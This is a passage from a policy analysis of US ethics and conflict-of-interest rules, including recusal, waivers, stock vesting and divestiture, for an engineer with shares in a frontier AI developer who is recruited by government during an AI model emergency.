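| Special government employee | Days | The government or nobody; X could pay in version A | Section 208 applies in full, section 209 does not, others are narrower | Possible in both versions, but her shares are a problem |
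| Direct hire | Weeks | The government | All | Possible in both versions, but her shares are a problem |
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Weeks | Home institution, agency or both | All the main ones | Excluded in version A; version B only from an eligible employer |
| Defense Department exchange | Weeks or longer | Her company | All the main ones | Version A, at the Defense Department only |
| New advisory committee | Weeks or months | The government or nobody | Depends on whether she speaks for herself or for industry | X's representative in version A; an individual member in version B |
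| US Tech Force | Months | The government | All | Nominated by X in version A; open application in version B |

Broadly, the quicker and looser an expert's tie to the government, the fewer ethics rules she has to follow. But an agency in a hurry could still apply the most important rule, section 208, by making the engineer a special government employee, which would take only slightly longer than adding her to a contract. An agency that chooses a contract for an expert with large shareholdings may be doing so because she would otherwise have to sell them to take part.

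### Moncef Slaoui and Operation Warp Speed

The best-known recent example is Moncef Slaoui, whom the Trump administration chose in May 2020 as chief adviser to Operation Warp Speed, its Covid-19 vaccine program. He had run the vaccine business of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) and sat on the board of Moderna, which was developing one of the leading vaccines. Few people knew more about taking a vaccine from research to mass production. He also held about $10 million of GSK shares and options on roughly 155,000 Moderna shares.

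The Department of Health and Human Services hired him as a contractor for $1, through a consulting firm that already worked for the government. He therefore did not have to obey section 208 or file the public financial disclosure required of senior officials.

Slaoui left Moderna's board and agreed to sell his Moderna shares. The shares were worth about $12 million after encouraging trial results pushed up their price on 18 May, and he promised to give the increase in their value since his appointment to cancer research. He kept his GSK shares, which he described as his retirement savings, and promised to donate any rise in their value to the National Institutes of Health. At the end of July the government agreed to pay GSK and its partner Sanofi up to $2.1 billion to develop and supply a vaccine.

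Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Slaoui's dismissal. Public Citizen, a consumer group, argued that he was doing an official's job and should follow the rules that apply to officials. The department replied that he was an adviser, that government officials made the contracting decisions, and that he had accepted ethics terms in his contract. This defence was reasonable as far as formal authority went, but officials had recruited Slaoui because they expected to rely on his judgement, and a chief adviser can influence decisions that others formally make.

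The programme succeeded. Regulators authorised Moderna's vaccine in December 2020, the same month GSK and Sanofi delayed theirs because it had worked poorly in older people. These outcomes give no reason to think Slaoui steered the programme towards GSK, but they cannot show whether his shares affected any particular advice.

His promise to donate the gains would work less well in an AI emergency. It removed his chance of profiting from a rise in GSK's share price, but he would still have lost money if the price fell. A vaccine programme can bring a company good or bad news, but an investigation of a failing model is likely to bring mostly bad news, so the engineer would still stand to lose money on her shares even if she made the same promise.

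### The US Tech Force

In December 2025 OPM launched the US Tech Force to place about 1,000 technologists in federal agencies for two-year terms. Most would be early in their careers, but some would be engineering managers on leave from technology companies. Pay would be $150,000 to $200,000 a year, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin launches US Tech Force to recruit temporary workers*. The Trump administration had spent much of that year closing the government's own technology teams and pushing out technologists.

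OPM named 29 companies as the first Tech Force partners, including OpenAI, Google Public Sector, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI. It later added nine more, including Scale AI. Anthropic is on neither list. The companies provide training and mentors, nominate their own employees, and consider Tech Force members for jobs afterwards.

A nominated manager takes unpaid leave for one or two years, joins the government's payroll and remains formally employed by the company. OPM said these managers would not have to sell their shares. In March 2026 the Justice Department advised that stock awarded before their government service could generally keep vesting. Scott Kupor, OPM's director, argued in *Pounding the Rock at OPM* (2026) that almost anyone worth recruiting from industry would have such stock, and that making them forfeit it would be unworkable. An OPM spokesperson expected the Justice Department's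 advice to matter mainly for the 100 or more managers coming from partner companies, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists still connected to their private employers*.

OPM told the Justice Department that members would work on discrete technology projects and not make policy, and asked the department to assume they would recuse themselves from any matter affecting their company. *The Trump administration is blurring the public and private sector workforce* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Kupor also said OPM would not put people from industry in a position to make purchasing decisions. He did not dismiss the danger of conflicts, but thought some risk was worth taking to bring in people with different experience. The Department of Commerce, CAISI's parent department, has more specific rules. Its *U.S. Tech Force Fellowship Program* (2026) requires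 a detailed analysis of each company nominee's duties to make sure that any conflicts are manageable.

Critics doubt that this is enough. Richard Painter, a White House ethics lawyer under George W. Bush, told Nextgov/FCW that he would never have allowed people with AI stock to advise the government on AI. Cynthia Brown of the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington asked whether members would serve the public or steer decisions towards their employers. Michael Fallings, an employment lawyer, asked which employer they would feel more loyal to.

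These objections are more serious for some work than for other work. A manager from X who modernises a benefits website can probably avoid decisions about X. Painter's objection is stronger for a manager who helps an agency choose and deploy AI systems, since her advice could affect X even when nobody mentions the company. During an incident involving X's model, she could not avoid decisions about X.

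Kupor's own investments have added to the dispute. When he promoted the programme in December 2025, he named as a partner the financial company Robinhood, in which he had a financial interest. In June 2026 he sold Robinhood shares worth between $1.7 million and $3.5 million, according to NOTUS's *OPM Director Scott Kupor Publicly Touted Robinhood. He's Also an Investor* (2026). On 21 August CREW asked OPM's inspector general to investigate what part he played in choosing the partners and whether he or other officials held stakes in any of them (*Request for investigation of OPM Director Scott Kupor's financial conflicts of interest*, 2026). Fortune (2025) reported that Kupor, a former managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had planned to remain a passive investor in 38 of its funds.

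In July, before CREW wrote its letter, OPM told NOTUS that Kupor had agreed to every sale and recusal the Office of Government Ethics proposed, and that the office had not suggested he sell his Robinhood holding because OPM had no financial relationship with the company. This answers only part of CREW's complaint. The test under section 208 is whether an official's work directly and predictably affects a company's finances, which can happen even if his agency pays the company nothing. But it is hard to show that a place on a list of partners would noticeably raise Robinhood's profits. CREW's letter raises a reasonable question about Kupor's conduct but does not establish that he broke the law.

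The programme has also grown slowly. Agencies had brought in only 10 people by May 2026 and about 60 by June (FedScoop, *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers*, 2026). By mid-November the total was about 500, half the original goal. An Energy Department official blamed lengthy onboarding, and a manager at another agency blamed the rules that give veterans preference. The Pentagon has started its own branch of the programme, War Force (Graham, *Pentagon launches 'War Force' initiative to onboard tech talent*, 2026). A bill in the House would give technology fellows a quicker path to permanent jobs (Newhouse, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*, 2026).

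So the Tech Force could not recruit someone on a Friday for work on Monday. It might still help in an emergency, because agencies could quickly reassign its members, who are already federal employees. But LawAI points out that the programme focuses more on modernising old government systems than on testing frontier models, so its members may mostly lack the right skills. The engineer in version A would have those skills, and if she were already a Tech Force manager at the Commerce Department, officials could move her to CAISI over the weekend. However, the recusal that OPM asked the Justice Department to assume would keep her from working on X's model.

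## When recusal removes the expert who is needed

Section 208, a criminal law, is the main legal obstacle to putting the engineer on the team that examines X's model. Officials who break it can go to prison for up to a year, or up to five years if they do so wilfully, and prosecutors don't have to show that the conflict changed anyone's advice.

### What section 208 prohibits

An official breaks section 208 if she takes part personally and substantially in a "particular matter" that would directly and predictably affect a financial interest she knows belongs to her or to someone whose interests the law treats as hers.

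Taking part personally means being directly involved, which includes supervising someone else's work. Taking part substantially means making a significant contribution, even if another official decides. The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* lists advice, recommendations and investigation alongside decisions, so leaving the final decision to a CAISI manager would not exempt the engineer. The health department defended Moncef Slaoui as only an adviser, but that would not have exempted him from section 208 if he had been an employee. Showing colleagues where X keeps its logs would probably be too minor to count, but telling them which entry reveals the fault might count even if it took ten seconds.

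A particular matter concerns specific people or companies, or a small, identifiable group of them. An investigation of X's model clearly qualifies. Government ethics rules also count, for example, a regulation that applies only to meat-packing companies, but not a safety rule for every employer in the country.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Disqualifying financial interests* requires the effect to be direct and predictable. An effect is direct if a close causal link connects the official action to the gain or loss, and predictable if there is a real possibility that it will happen, even if nobody knows the amount. A finding that X's model is unsafe would almost certainly meet this test, because X could lose customers and its shares could fall. A general paper on the same type of fault might not, if it would hurt X only after several other agencies had chosen to act on it. Regulations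 exempt small holdings in listed companies, but a $2 million holding is far above the limits.

The law treats the interests of an official's spouse, minor children and employer, among others, as her own. This matters most in version A. The Justice Department's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209 to Continued Receipt* (2026) describes a Tech Force member on unpaid leave from a company as "formally still employed" there. By the same reasoning, X would still be the engineer's employer while she was on leave, and its gains and losses would count as hers. She would therefore have a conflict even if she had never owned a share, and selling all her holdings over the weekend would not remove it.

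In version B, X's interests stopped counting as hers when she left. They would count again if she started negotiating to go back.

### The rule on former employers

A separate regulation, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Personal and business relationships* (2025), covers ties that might make people doubt an official's impartiality. Under it, an official should generally stay out of a matter involving a company she left within the past year if a reasonable person who knew the facts would question her impartiality. The engineer in version B left eight months ago, so this rule would apply to her for another four months even if she sold her shares. The regulation expressly makes her reputation for honesty irrelevant.

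The Code of Federal Regulations lengthens the recusal period to two years, unless the agency waives it, for an official who has received a "covered payment" from a former employer. This is roughly a large payment outside the company's normal pay and benefits, made after the company learned that the official might join the government. If X heard on Friday that officials wanted the engineer and then sent her a generous bonus, she would face the two-year ban.

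Officials should also consider ties that the regulation does not list. In one of its examples, a Defense Department employee is testing a jet engine, and the employee's lifelong best friend runs the division that makes it. The employee could reasonably decide to step aside. A former X engineer whose closest friend leads the company's model team might do the same, however long ago she left.

Unlike section 208, this rule lets an agency weigh its need for an employee against the doubts about them. An official can authorise the employee to take part after considering, among other things, how sensitive the matter is, how much discretion they would have and how hard it would be to give the work to somebody else. In one of the regulation's examples, an employee of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has just joined from a brokerage that the agency is investigating for insider trading.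 The agency may be unable to justify letting them work on the investigation, though it might let them handle a routine filing. In another, a tax official learns that their child has taken a job at a company they are auditing. The agency might let them finish because the audit is almost done, nobody else knows the case well and other officials will review the result.

The engineer's case is as sensitive as the brokerage investigation, and she may be as hard to replace as the tax official. But the tax official learned about the case while working for the government, while the engineer learned about the model by working for X, which is also why people doubt her.

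An agency could give this authorisation in an afternoon, and need not put it in writing unless she asks. But it cannot do so while her participation would violate section 208. In version A she would first have to obtain a waiver, while in version B she could sell her shares instead.

### What the engineer could work on

The table assumes that the government has made the engineer an employee and has not given her a waiver.

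| Task | Version A | Version B, with shares | Version B, after selling them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching officials how such models work in general | Probably yes | Probably yes | Yes |
| Explaining how this model's architecture bears on the fault | No | No | With authorisation |
| Estimating how severe the failure is | No | No | With authorisation |
| Recommending a shutdown | No | No | With authorisation |
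| Drafting rules for frontier developers only | No | No | Yes |
| Drafting rules for every business that uses AI | Probably yes | Probably yes | Yes |

Explaining the architecture is the hardest task to classify. A lecture on how language models process text is not about X, but she has started to diagnose the fault if she explains that one component of X's model could have produced the harmful output. The conversation could move from one to the other within a minute, so an ethics official would have trouble enforcing the boundary. Richard Painter, the former White House ethics lawyer, said in Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* that he would not have an ethics lawyer "babysit" an adviser with AI stock.

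The last column means that once the engineer had sold her shares, she could help write rules for X and its competitors on her first day, because the rule on former employers covers only matters with specific parties. Yet she would need permission to examine a single X model, even though rules for the whole industry could affect X more and for longer. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a supervisor can still keep an employee from working on industry-wide rules if it would look bad.

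### Waivers and the tests for them

Section 208 allows two main kinds of individual waiver. The first is available to most officials, including special government employees. The person must fully disclose the matter and her interest, and the official who appoints her must then decide in writing, before she starts, that the interest is too small to be likely to compromise her work. The second is only for special government employees on advisory committees, and it requires the appointing official to certify that the need for their services outweighs the potential for a conflict of interest.

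Because of this difference, a CAISI manager who wanted the engineer on the technical team in an emergency could not lawfully write that she had a serious conflict but was indispensable. The manager would have to find that $2 million of X's shares was too little to affect her work. The waiver regulations list the need for a person's services as a factor, but only in judging whether the interest is likely to affect that person's work, and an urgent need for the engineer would not reduce her shareholding.

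The government could appoint her to an existing advisory committee and use the more generous test. She could then help the committee assess the failure, but the waiver would cover only her committee work and would not let her run CAISI's tests.

A waiver would be especially hard to justify in version A, because it would have to cover X's own financial interest, which could run to billions of dollars. The Justice Department's advice on vesting also assumed recusal, but if a waiver let the engineer examine X's model, her $600,000 of unvested stock might look like payment from X for her government work. Officials could avoid this problem by making her a special government employee, because section 209 would then not apply to her. In a footnote, Justice Department lawyers suggested that a company with an unusually strong relationship to an agency might choose not to lend people to it. X might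 have such a relationship with CAISI if the center regularly tests X's models.

An ethics lawyer's verbal assurance on Friday night would not adequately replace a waiver. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standards of Ethical Conduct for Employees of the Executive Branch* protects an employee from disciplinary action if she discloses all the facts and follows such advice in good faith. It does not protect her from prosecution if she breaks a criminal law, though prosecutors may take her good faith into account. A written waiver, if she keeps to its terms, removes the section 208 problem and also settles the question of impartiality under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Impartiality in Performing Official Duties*.

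### Recent waivers for officials with AI holdings

The best-known recent waivers went to David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025. He served as an unpaid special government employee while remaining a partner at his firm, Craft Ventures. In March 2025 the White House gave him one waiver for cryptocurrency and another for AI, finding that his remaining investments were not substantial enough to affect his work.

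The White House justified the cryptocurrency waiver by how small Sacks's remaining stakes were relative to his total investments. He and his firm had sold more than $200 million of digital assets, and his remaining stakes in private digital-asset companies made up less than 3.8 per cent of his investments, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). This reasoning makes some sense, because a rich person may care little about a small part of a large fortune. But it also makes waivers easier to justify for the very rich. The engineer's $2 million would be 3.8 per cent of her investments only if she had about $53 million invested. If most of her savings are in X's shares, she would have a much weaker case for a waiver than an official with a larger stake and a larger fortune.

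The dispute over the AI waiver was mainly about what counts as an AI company. The New York Times' *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025) counted 449 AI-related investments that Sacks had kept, directly or through his firm. The White House had classified only 11 of them as AI interests and the other 438 as software or hardware companies, although 41 had "AI" in their names. It argued that many of the software companies did not yet use AI materially in their core business, but accepted that many probably would. It also said Sacks had sold, or started to sell, more than 99 per cent of his holdings in companies that might raise a conflict. The Times' count is broad, since a company that advertises an AI feature may gain little from AI policy. But the public filings did not give the value of the stakes he kept, so outsiders could not check how much he stood to gain.

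Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called the waivers a sham and compared them to "a presidential pardon in advance", according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). She argued that they lacked rigorous, objective analysis and were meant to let Sacks profit from his position. Sacks replied that he had sold investments worth hundreds of millions of dollars, that the job had cost him money, and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers. Warren had asked that office in May 2025 whether it supported the cryptocurrency waiver. In that waiver, the White House said it had consulted the office but stressed that the decision was its own.

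Mitchell (2026) reported in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* that Sacks left the post in March 2026 after reaching the 130-day limit and became co-chair of the president's council of advisers on science and technology. The council is an advisory committee, so its members can qualify for the waiver granted when the need for their services outweighs the conflict of interest.

His waivers are a poor guide to the engineer's case because he mostly worked on policy for whole industries, whereas she would examine one company's product. A closer comparison is a waiver that the SEC gave an unnamed investigator in May 2026. According to Raw Story's *Trump official's waiver sparks SEC ethics uproar* (2026), which relayed a NOTUS investigation, the investigator could keep shares in three companies under investigation: Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind. The SEC's human-resources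 director found the stake not substantial enough to affect the investigator's integrity. Craig Holman of Public Citizen, who reviewed the waiver, said the shares were a significant part of the investigator's assets and that the SEC should make the investigator sell them or find someone else. Of more than 250 waivers issued since Trump returned to office, this was the only one that hid the recipient's name.

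The White House itself has given waivers to only five officials in Trump's second term, according to NOTUS's *The White House Gave an Anti-Fraud Leader a Conflict-of-Interest Waiver*. In April 2026 it gave one to Jetson Leder-Luis, an economist who helps lead an anti-fraud task force and whose wife had $237,558 of unvested Amazon stock. The White House counsel cited his expertise and noted that he was one of several decision-makers and did not have the final say. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, said the facts in the waiver did not suggest serious ethics concerns, but that his office should watch for conflicts. The engineer could have a similarly limited role, but she holds stock worth more than eight times as much, and it is in the company that would be under investigation.

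### The argument from necessity

Officials who want the engineer on the team despite her conflict might reason like this:

1. Only she can diagnose the fault in time.
2. Waiting for someone else would do more harm than her bias might.
3. The rest of the team can contain her bias.
4. The government should therefore let her take part.

If the premises are true, the conclusion is hard to reject, at least ethically, but each premise is open to doubt.

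Officials in a hurry may think only one person can help simply because they have not looked for others. During the Deepwater Horizon spill, the Energy Department managed without Steven Koonin, BP's former chief scientist. The hydrologist who explained the low pressure in the well worked for the government and needed only the readings. In version B, X's current engineers almost certainly know more about the failing model than she does. The government might still need her because she can tell whether their answers are complete and she no longer works for X. In version A, her knowledge is more recent, but officials could get much of it by questioning her as X's employee, without giving her an official role.

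The harm from a delay depends on whether anyone can stop the model. If X can take it offline, waiting two days may mainly cost X and its customers money. If attackers have stolen the weights and are running their own copies, X cannot switch those off, and each hour of delay may harm the public. Using the engineer could also cause delay, because if she wrongly says the fault is minor, the government may lose more time than it would have spent finding someone else.

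The engineer should take part if her help would prevent more harm than her bias would be expected to cause. Suppose she would save 48 hours and the failure does $5 million of damage an hour, so that her help is worth $240 million. If there is a 10 per cent chance that her bias leads to a $1 billion mistake, the expected cost is $100 million, and she should take part. If the mistake would cost $5 billion, the expected cost is $500 million, and she should not. If reviewers would catch 60 per cent of such mistakes, the expected cost falls to $200 million, and she should take part. But to do this calculation, officials would need to know how severe the failure is, which is one of the things they want the engineer to tell them.

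The most doubtful premise is that colleagues can contain her bias, because it conflicts with the premise that only she can diagnose the fault. If nobody else understands the model well enough to find the fault, it is unclear who could tell that her diagnosis was wrong. CAISI would struggle to compensate through outside review because, ABC News reported, it has stopped publishing its research.

But checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. If the engineer says that a particular component causes the harmful output, a less knowledgeable colleague can disable that component and see whether the output stops. A claim that the fault is rare, or that nothing else is wrong, is much harder to check, because her colleagues would have to search for failures that she says do not exist. Such reassuring claims would also protect the value of her shares. Necessity is therefore a fairly strong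 argument for letting her help find the fault, but a much weaker one for letting her judge its severity or decide when the model can go back online.

Even a sound argument would not make her participation legal, because Section 208 has no exception for emergencies. An agency convinced that it needed her would have to obtain a waiver on the ground that her interest was insubstantial, hire her through a contractor, or question her without appointing her.

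### What judges do when everyone has a conflict

Under the rule of necessity, a judge with a conflict may hear a case if no judge without one can. The US Supreme Court relied on this rule in *United States v. Will* (1980), a dispute over federal judges' pay in which every federal judge had a financial interest. The Court traced the rule back to 1430, when an English court let the Chancellor of Oxford judge a case to which he was a party because no one else could.

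The comparison only partly supports using the engineer. Judges invoke the rule when a case would otherwise go unheard, which is a stricter test than whether someone is the best available expert. Judges also usually explain their decisions publicly, which helps others challenge them. But an emergency team may work in secret, and its advice may take effect at once.

An English case from 1852, *Dimes v. Grand Junction Canal*, is closer to the engineer's position. Lord Cottenham, the Lord Chancellor, had ruled in favour of a canal company in which he owned shares. The House of Lords set aside his ruling, although nobody suggested that the shares had influenced him. But it accepted that he could, out of necessity, sign the order needed for the case to reach the Lords, because nobody else had the power to sign it.

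Congress could apply the same principle to emergencies by creating a need-based waiver for technical staff. An agency would have to record whom else it had tried to recruit, limit the expert to tasks that nobody else could do, and publish the waiver within days. The engineer could then help trace the fault in X's model, while officials with no stake in X decided whether to shut the model down. Agencies might start to treat every urgent project as an emergency. Having each waiver expire after a short period, such as 14 days, would reduce that risk and give the government time to find someone else.

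## Shares and unvested stock in the developer

How much the engineer could lose, and whether she can get rid of her stock in time, depend on how X pays its staff and whether its shares trade on a stock exchange.

### How frontier developers pay staff in stock

Frontier developers pay staff much of their income in equity, often as restricted stock units (RSUs), which are promises to deliver shares later if the employee stays. A company might award an engineer 12,000 RSUs and deliver 1,000 shares each quarter for three years. If she leaves after a year, she keeps 4,000 shares and usually loses the rest. Private companies often also wait to deliver shares until they list on a stock exchange or find a buyer, because staff would otherwise owe income tax on shares they couldn't sell.

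Other companies, especially young ones, grant options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. Bad news can reduce the value of an option by a much larger percentage than the value of a share. If a share trades at $100 and the engineer may buy it for $80, she would gain $20 by exercising her option. A 20 per cent fall in the share price would wipe out that gain.

OpenAI used to give staff its own form of equity, called profit participation units, which entitled them to part of the company's future profits. It replaced these units with ordinary stock in October 2025, when it reorganised as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The units would have created much the same conflict of interest as shares, because their value also depended on the company's success.

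Staff at a private company usually need its permission to sell their shares. Many wait for a tender offer, in which investors chosen by the company buy some of their shares at a set price. Current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of stock this way in October 2025. Under US rules, a tender offer must stay open for at least 20 working days, so the engineer could not use one to sell over a weekend.

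Private marketplaces would not be much quicker. Forge, for example, arranges sales only with the company's explicit approval, according to its *Anthropic IPO*. Before Anthropic listed its shares, it warned buyers and sellers against unauthorised deals, but Axios expected little enforcement in *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026). Some investment funds had signed contracts with authorised shareholders that worked as derivatives, which a company would struggle to police. Such a contract might pass the engineer's gains and losses to somebody else, but she would still own the shares and might be breaking her agreement with X.

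### Which developers have listed their shares

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), for a total of about $93.5 billion. The shares closed at $91.88 on 4 December, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026). MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) puts the number of shares outstanding at about 13.4 billion, so the company was worth roughly $1.23 trillion at that price.

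OpenAI is still private. It filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, when its valuation was $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. In August its finance chief told staff that it would list in 2027 or sooner, as Dina reported in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (2026). By 1 December it was aiming for the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It was also trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after a September plan that valued it at $1.4 trillion or more drew too little interest.

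Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which went public as Google in 2004. DeepMind's staff can usually sell vested shares within days, and a failing model would probably hurt Alphabet less than it would hurt a company that sells little except AI.

Even after a listing, staff may have to wait to sell their shares. Under lock-up agreements, existing shareholders promise not to sell for a time, so that heavy selling doesn't push down the price. Anthropic's staff could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day, according to Dina's *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (2026). The prospectus also allowed former employees to sell some shares that day. MarketWatch reports that more of the locked-up shares become available on four dates between 15 December and 2 February, and after each earnings report over the following year.

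If X had listed on the same terms two weeks before the incident, the engineer could have sold about $200,000 of her vested shares. Much of the rest might stay locked up for months. The banks that manage an offering can usually release a shareholder early, but officials would be negotiating over her shares with X's bankers, and probably with X, while investigating the company.

Securities law can also delay a sale. According to *Shares Eligible for Future Sale*, the law firm Cooley's model text for a prospectus, shares from RSUs and options are "restricted securities", which holders can sell publicly only after registration or under an exemption. Companies commonly register their staff's shares around the time of a listing, so this is mainly a problem at private companies.

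### The March 2026 opinion on outside pay

In version A, X would keep delivering stock to the engineer while she worked for the government. If her $600,000 of RSUs vested in equal instalments over three years, she would receive $50,000 of stock each quarter. That is slightly more than the $48,800 a typical CAISI specialist earns in a quarter, based on IFP's figure.

A Justice Department opinion of 3 March 2026 lets Tech Force managers keep stock awarded earlier, although this might seem to break section 209's ban on outside pay. Both the employee and the company can face prison and fines for breaking the ban. The opinion uses the hypothetical example of an employee whose company awarded him restricted stock units (RSUs) in December 2024 and gave him unpaid leave to join a federal agency in January 2026.

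The lawyers asked whether there was an "intentional, direct link" between the stock and his government service. They used six factors, which the table applies to him and to the engineer, supposing she were examining X's model at CAISI.

| Factor | Employee in the opinion | Engineer in version A |
|---|---|---|
| Dealings between the agency and the company | The company is one of the agency's contractors and has many other customers | CAISI is small and may test X's models regularly |
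| Employee's power to influence the agency for the company | Little, because he recuses himself and does not make policy | Considerable |
| Company's stated intention | Not to pay for government service | X could say the same |
| Other signs of the company's motive | The stock rewards past work and encourages him to stay with the company | The same for old awards, but not for one made during the crisis |
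| Whether people outside government get the same benefit | Yes, on other kinds of leave | Depends on X's leave policy |
| Whether the payment depends on government service | No, the company fixed the schedule in 2024 | No, if X fixed the schedule before Friday |

His stock would vest on the same dates if he were working at the company or on parental leave, which suggested that the company was not paying him to serve the government. The lawyers had reasoned similarly in 2022 about a Stanford academic who kept a discounted mortgage while on leave for government service. Their conclusion also covers options whose vesting depends only on time.

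New awards are riskier. The lawyers said that RSUs granted during government service could sometimes create the forbidden link. They declined to say how they would treat a discretionary award made just after a company nominated someone for the Tech Force, and advised companies to make any such awards before choosing nominees. In a crisis, X might offer its engineers extra stock to keep them. If this engineer received some in the week she joined CAISI, it could easily look like payment for her government work.

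The lawyers' conclusion depends on the recruits recusing themselves and doing non-policy work, which OPM had asked them to assume. OPM also described the recruits as young and relatively inexperienced, unlike an engineer whom officials call because she understands a failing frontier model. The hypothetical company was large, diversified and publicly listed, and the lawyers did not consider executives' pay or start-ups.

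OpenAI is not listed. If its restricted stock units vested only after a listing, they would not fit the lawyers' assumption that vesting depended only on staying employed. Anthropic is now listed, but it awarded much of its staff's stock while it was private.

Kevin Hennecken, the OPM adviser who requested the opinion, pointed out that it binds the executive branch, as Grace Dille reported for MeriTalk. The opinion does not bind courts, and a later administration could withdraw it.

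Kupor asked why pay earned in earlier years should count as payment for government service just because it vests during that service. This is a persuasive argument about section 209, but the opinion lets a secondee keep her stock on the assumption that she does not work on her employer's failure. The lawyers took RSUs as a sign that a company wants to keep its staff, and quoted a federal court's remark that RSUs align employees' financial incentives with the company's. That makes the stock look less like payment for government work, but it is also the reason to worry about an engineer who is judging X's model.

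### What a finding against X could cost the engineer

Suppose the engineer in version A works for the government for four months, close to the limit for a special government employee. She would earn about $65,000, based on IFP's figure. The table compares this with what she would lose, before tax, if the team's finding cut X's share price by 5 or 20 per cent.

| Fall in share price | Loss on $2 million of vested shares | Loss on $600,000 of unvested stock | Total loss | Multiple of her government pay |
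|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | $100,000 | $30,000 | $130,000 | 2 |
| 20 per cent | $400,000 | $120,000 | $520,000 | 8 |

Falls of this size are realistic. CrowdStrike's shares lost more than a fifth of their value in two trading days in July 2024 after its faulty security update crashed millions of Windows computers. BP lost about half its value in the two months after the Deepwater Horizon explosion. In both cases investors reacted to the failure itself and its likely costs, not only to an official finding.

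If X's failure is already public, its share price may have dropped before the engineer starts work, and a reassuring report could raise it again. A 10 per cent rise would add $260,000 to stock now worth $2.6 million, so she could profit from playing down the fault as well as avoid a loss.

AI share prices also move a lot for other reasons. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed the next day at $88.30, a fall of about 21 per cent, which MarketWatch linked to the large number of shares that might come onto the market. EconoTimes reported that they rose almost 11 per cent on 4 December. The engineer might therefore find it hard to tell how much a finding had cost her, but she would still have good reason to expect a bad one to lower the price.

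She could also forfeit all $600,000 of her unvested stock if her findings led to a quarrel and she lost her job. That is more than she would lose on her entire holding if the price fell by 20 per cent. If both happened, she would lose $1 million.

### Exemptions and selling

Under government-wide rules, an official may work on a case involving a listed company if she, her spouse and her minor children together own no more than $15,000 of its shares. The engineer in version B would have to sell more than 99 per cent of her holding to qualify.

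This exemption covers only publicly traded securities, so it does not apply to a directly held stake in OpenAI, however small. An official with $5,000 of OpenAI shares would have to stay out of an investigation of OpenAI or obtain a waiver, while a colleague with $15,000 of Anthropic shares could investigate Anthropic. One justification for the difference is that private shares are harder to value and sell.

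Selling all the shares is the cleanest remedy. If X is listed and the engineer's shares are unrestricted, she could sell them on Monday morning. In version B, that would end her conflict under section 208. Officials would need to be careful what they told her on Friday, though, since selling because of secret news of the failure could be insider trading.

If an expert cannot sell her stock in the developer yet, promising to sell it later does not remove the conflict. New senior officials often get about 90 days to sell their shares, but they must keep out of matters affecting the company until they have sold. The worst of an AI emergency could be over by then.

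In version A the engineer also has RSUs, which she cannot sell because she does not own the shares yet. She could give them up, losing $600,000, or X could deliver them early. Justice Department lawyers approved early delivery of a federal employee's stock in 2002, in a case where the company had made similar arrangements for other people who had left. During an investigation, however, X would be doing a valuable favour for one of the people investigating it. She would also have to resign from X to end her conflict.

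### Tax relief for officials who sell

Selling can produce a large tax bill. Suppose the engineer's vested shares were worth $500,000 when she received them and are worth $2 million now. Her taxable gain would be $1.5 million, and at the top federal rate of 23.8 per cent she would owe up to $357,000.

An official can postpone this tax with a certificate of divestiture from the Office of Government Ethics. She must get the certificate before she sells, then put the proceeds into US Treasury securities or diversified funds within 60 days. She pays the tax when she sells those investments. The certificate does not postpone the income tax due when RSUs vest.

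Special government employees and contractors cannot get a certificate, so the quickest ways of hiring the engineer would leave her with the full tax bill. An agency could make her eligible by giving her a longer appointment, but she would have to wait for the certificate before selling, and section 209 would then apply to her. The certificate would not make private or locked-up shares any easier to sell.

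Congress could extend the relief to surge experts. The extension would need safeguards, because a rich shareholder might otherwise take a government job for a few weeks mainly to postpone tax.

### Blind trusts and promises to donate

In a qualified blind trust, an independent trustee manages an official's investments without telling her what the trust buys or sells. The trust would not end the engineer's conflict immediately, because she would know that she had just put X's shares into it. The law treats those shares as hers until the trustee tells her they have been sold or are worth less than $1,000. The Office of Government Ethics must approve the trust, and must specifically approve the inclusion of any shares with restrictions on their sale. If the trustee could not sell X's shares for six months, the engineer's conflict would continue during that time.

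A promise to donate any gains, like Moncef Slaoui's, would leave her exposed to a fall in X's share price. It also would not satisfy section 208, because she would still own the shares.

If X allowed the transfer, she could give the shares away outright, even without a market for them. That would end her financial interest in them, but she would be giving up $2 million for a job that pays about $65,000, and in version A she would still be an employee of X.

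## Loyalty to a past or future employer

Even if the engineer has sold all her shares in X and given up her unvested stock, she may have reasons to go easy on the company or to be too hard on it. A loyalty conflict is a conflict of interest that comes from a person's career and relationships rather than from anything she owns.

### Ties that outlast the shares

In version A, the engineer has a job to go back to. X's managers will choose her next project and decide her bonus, and she will know this even if nobody threatens her. X could promise in writing not to punish her for an unwelcome finding, but she would struggle to prove that a dull assignment a year later was a punishment.

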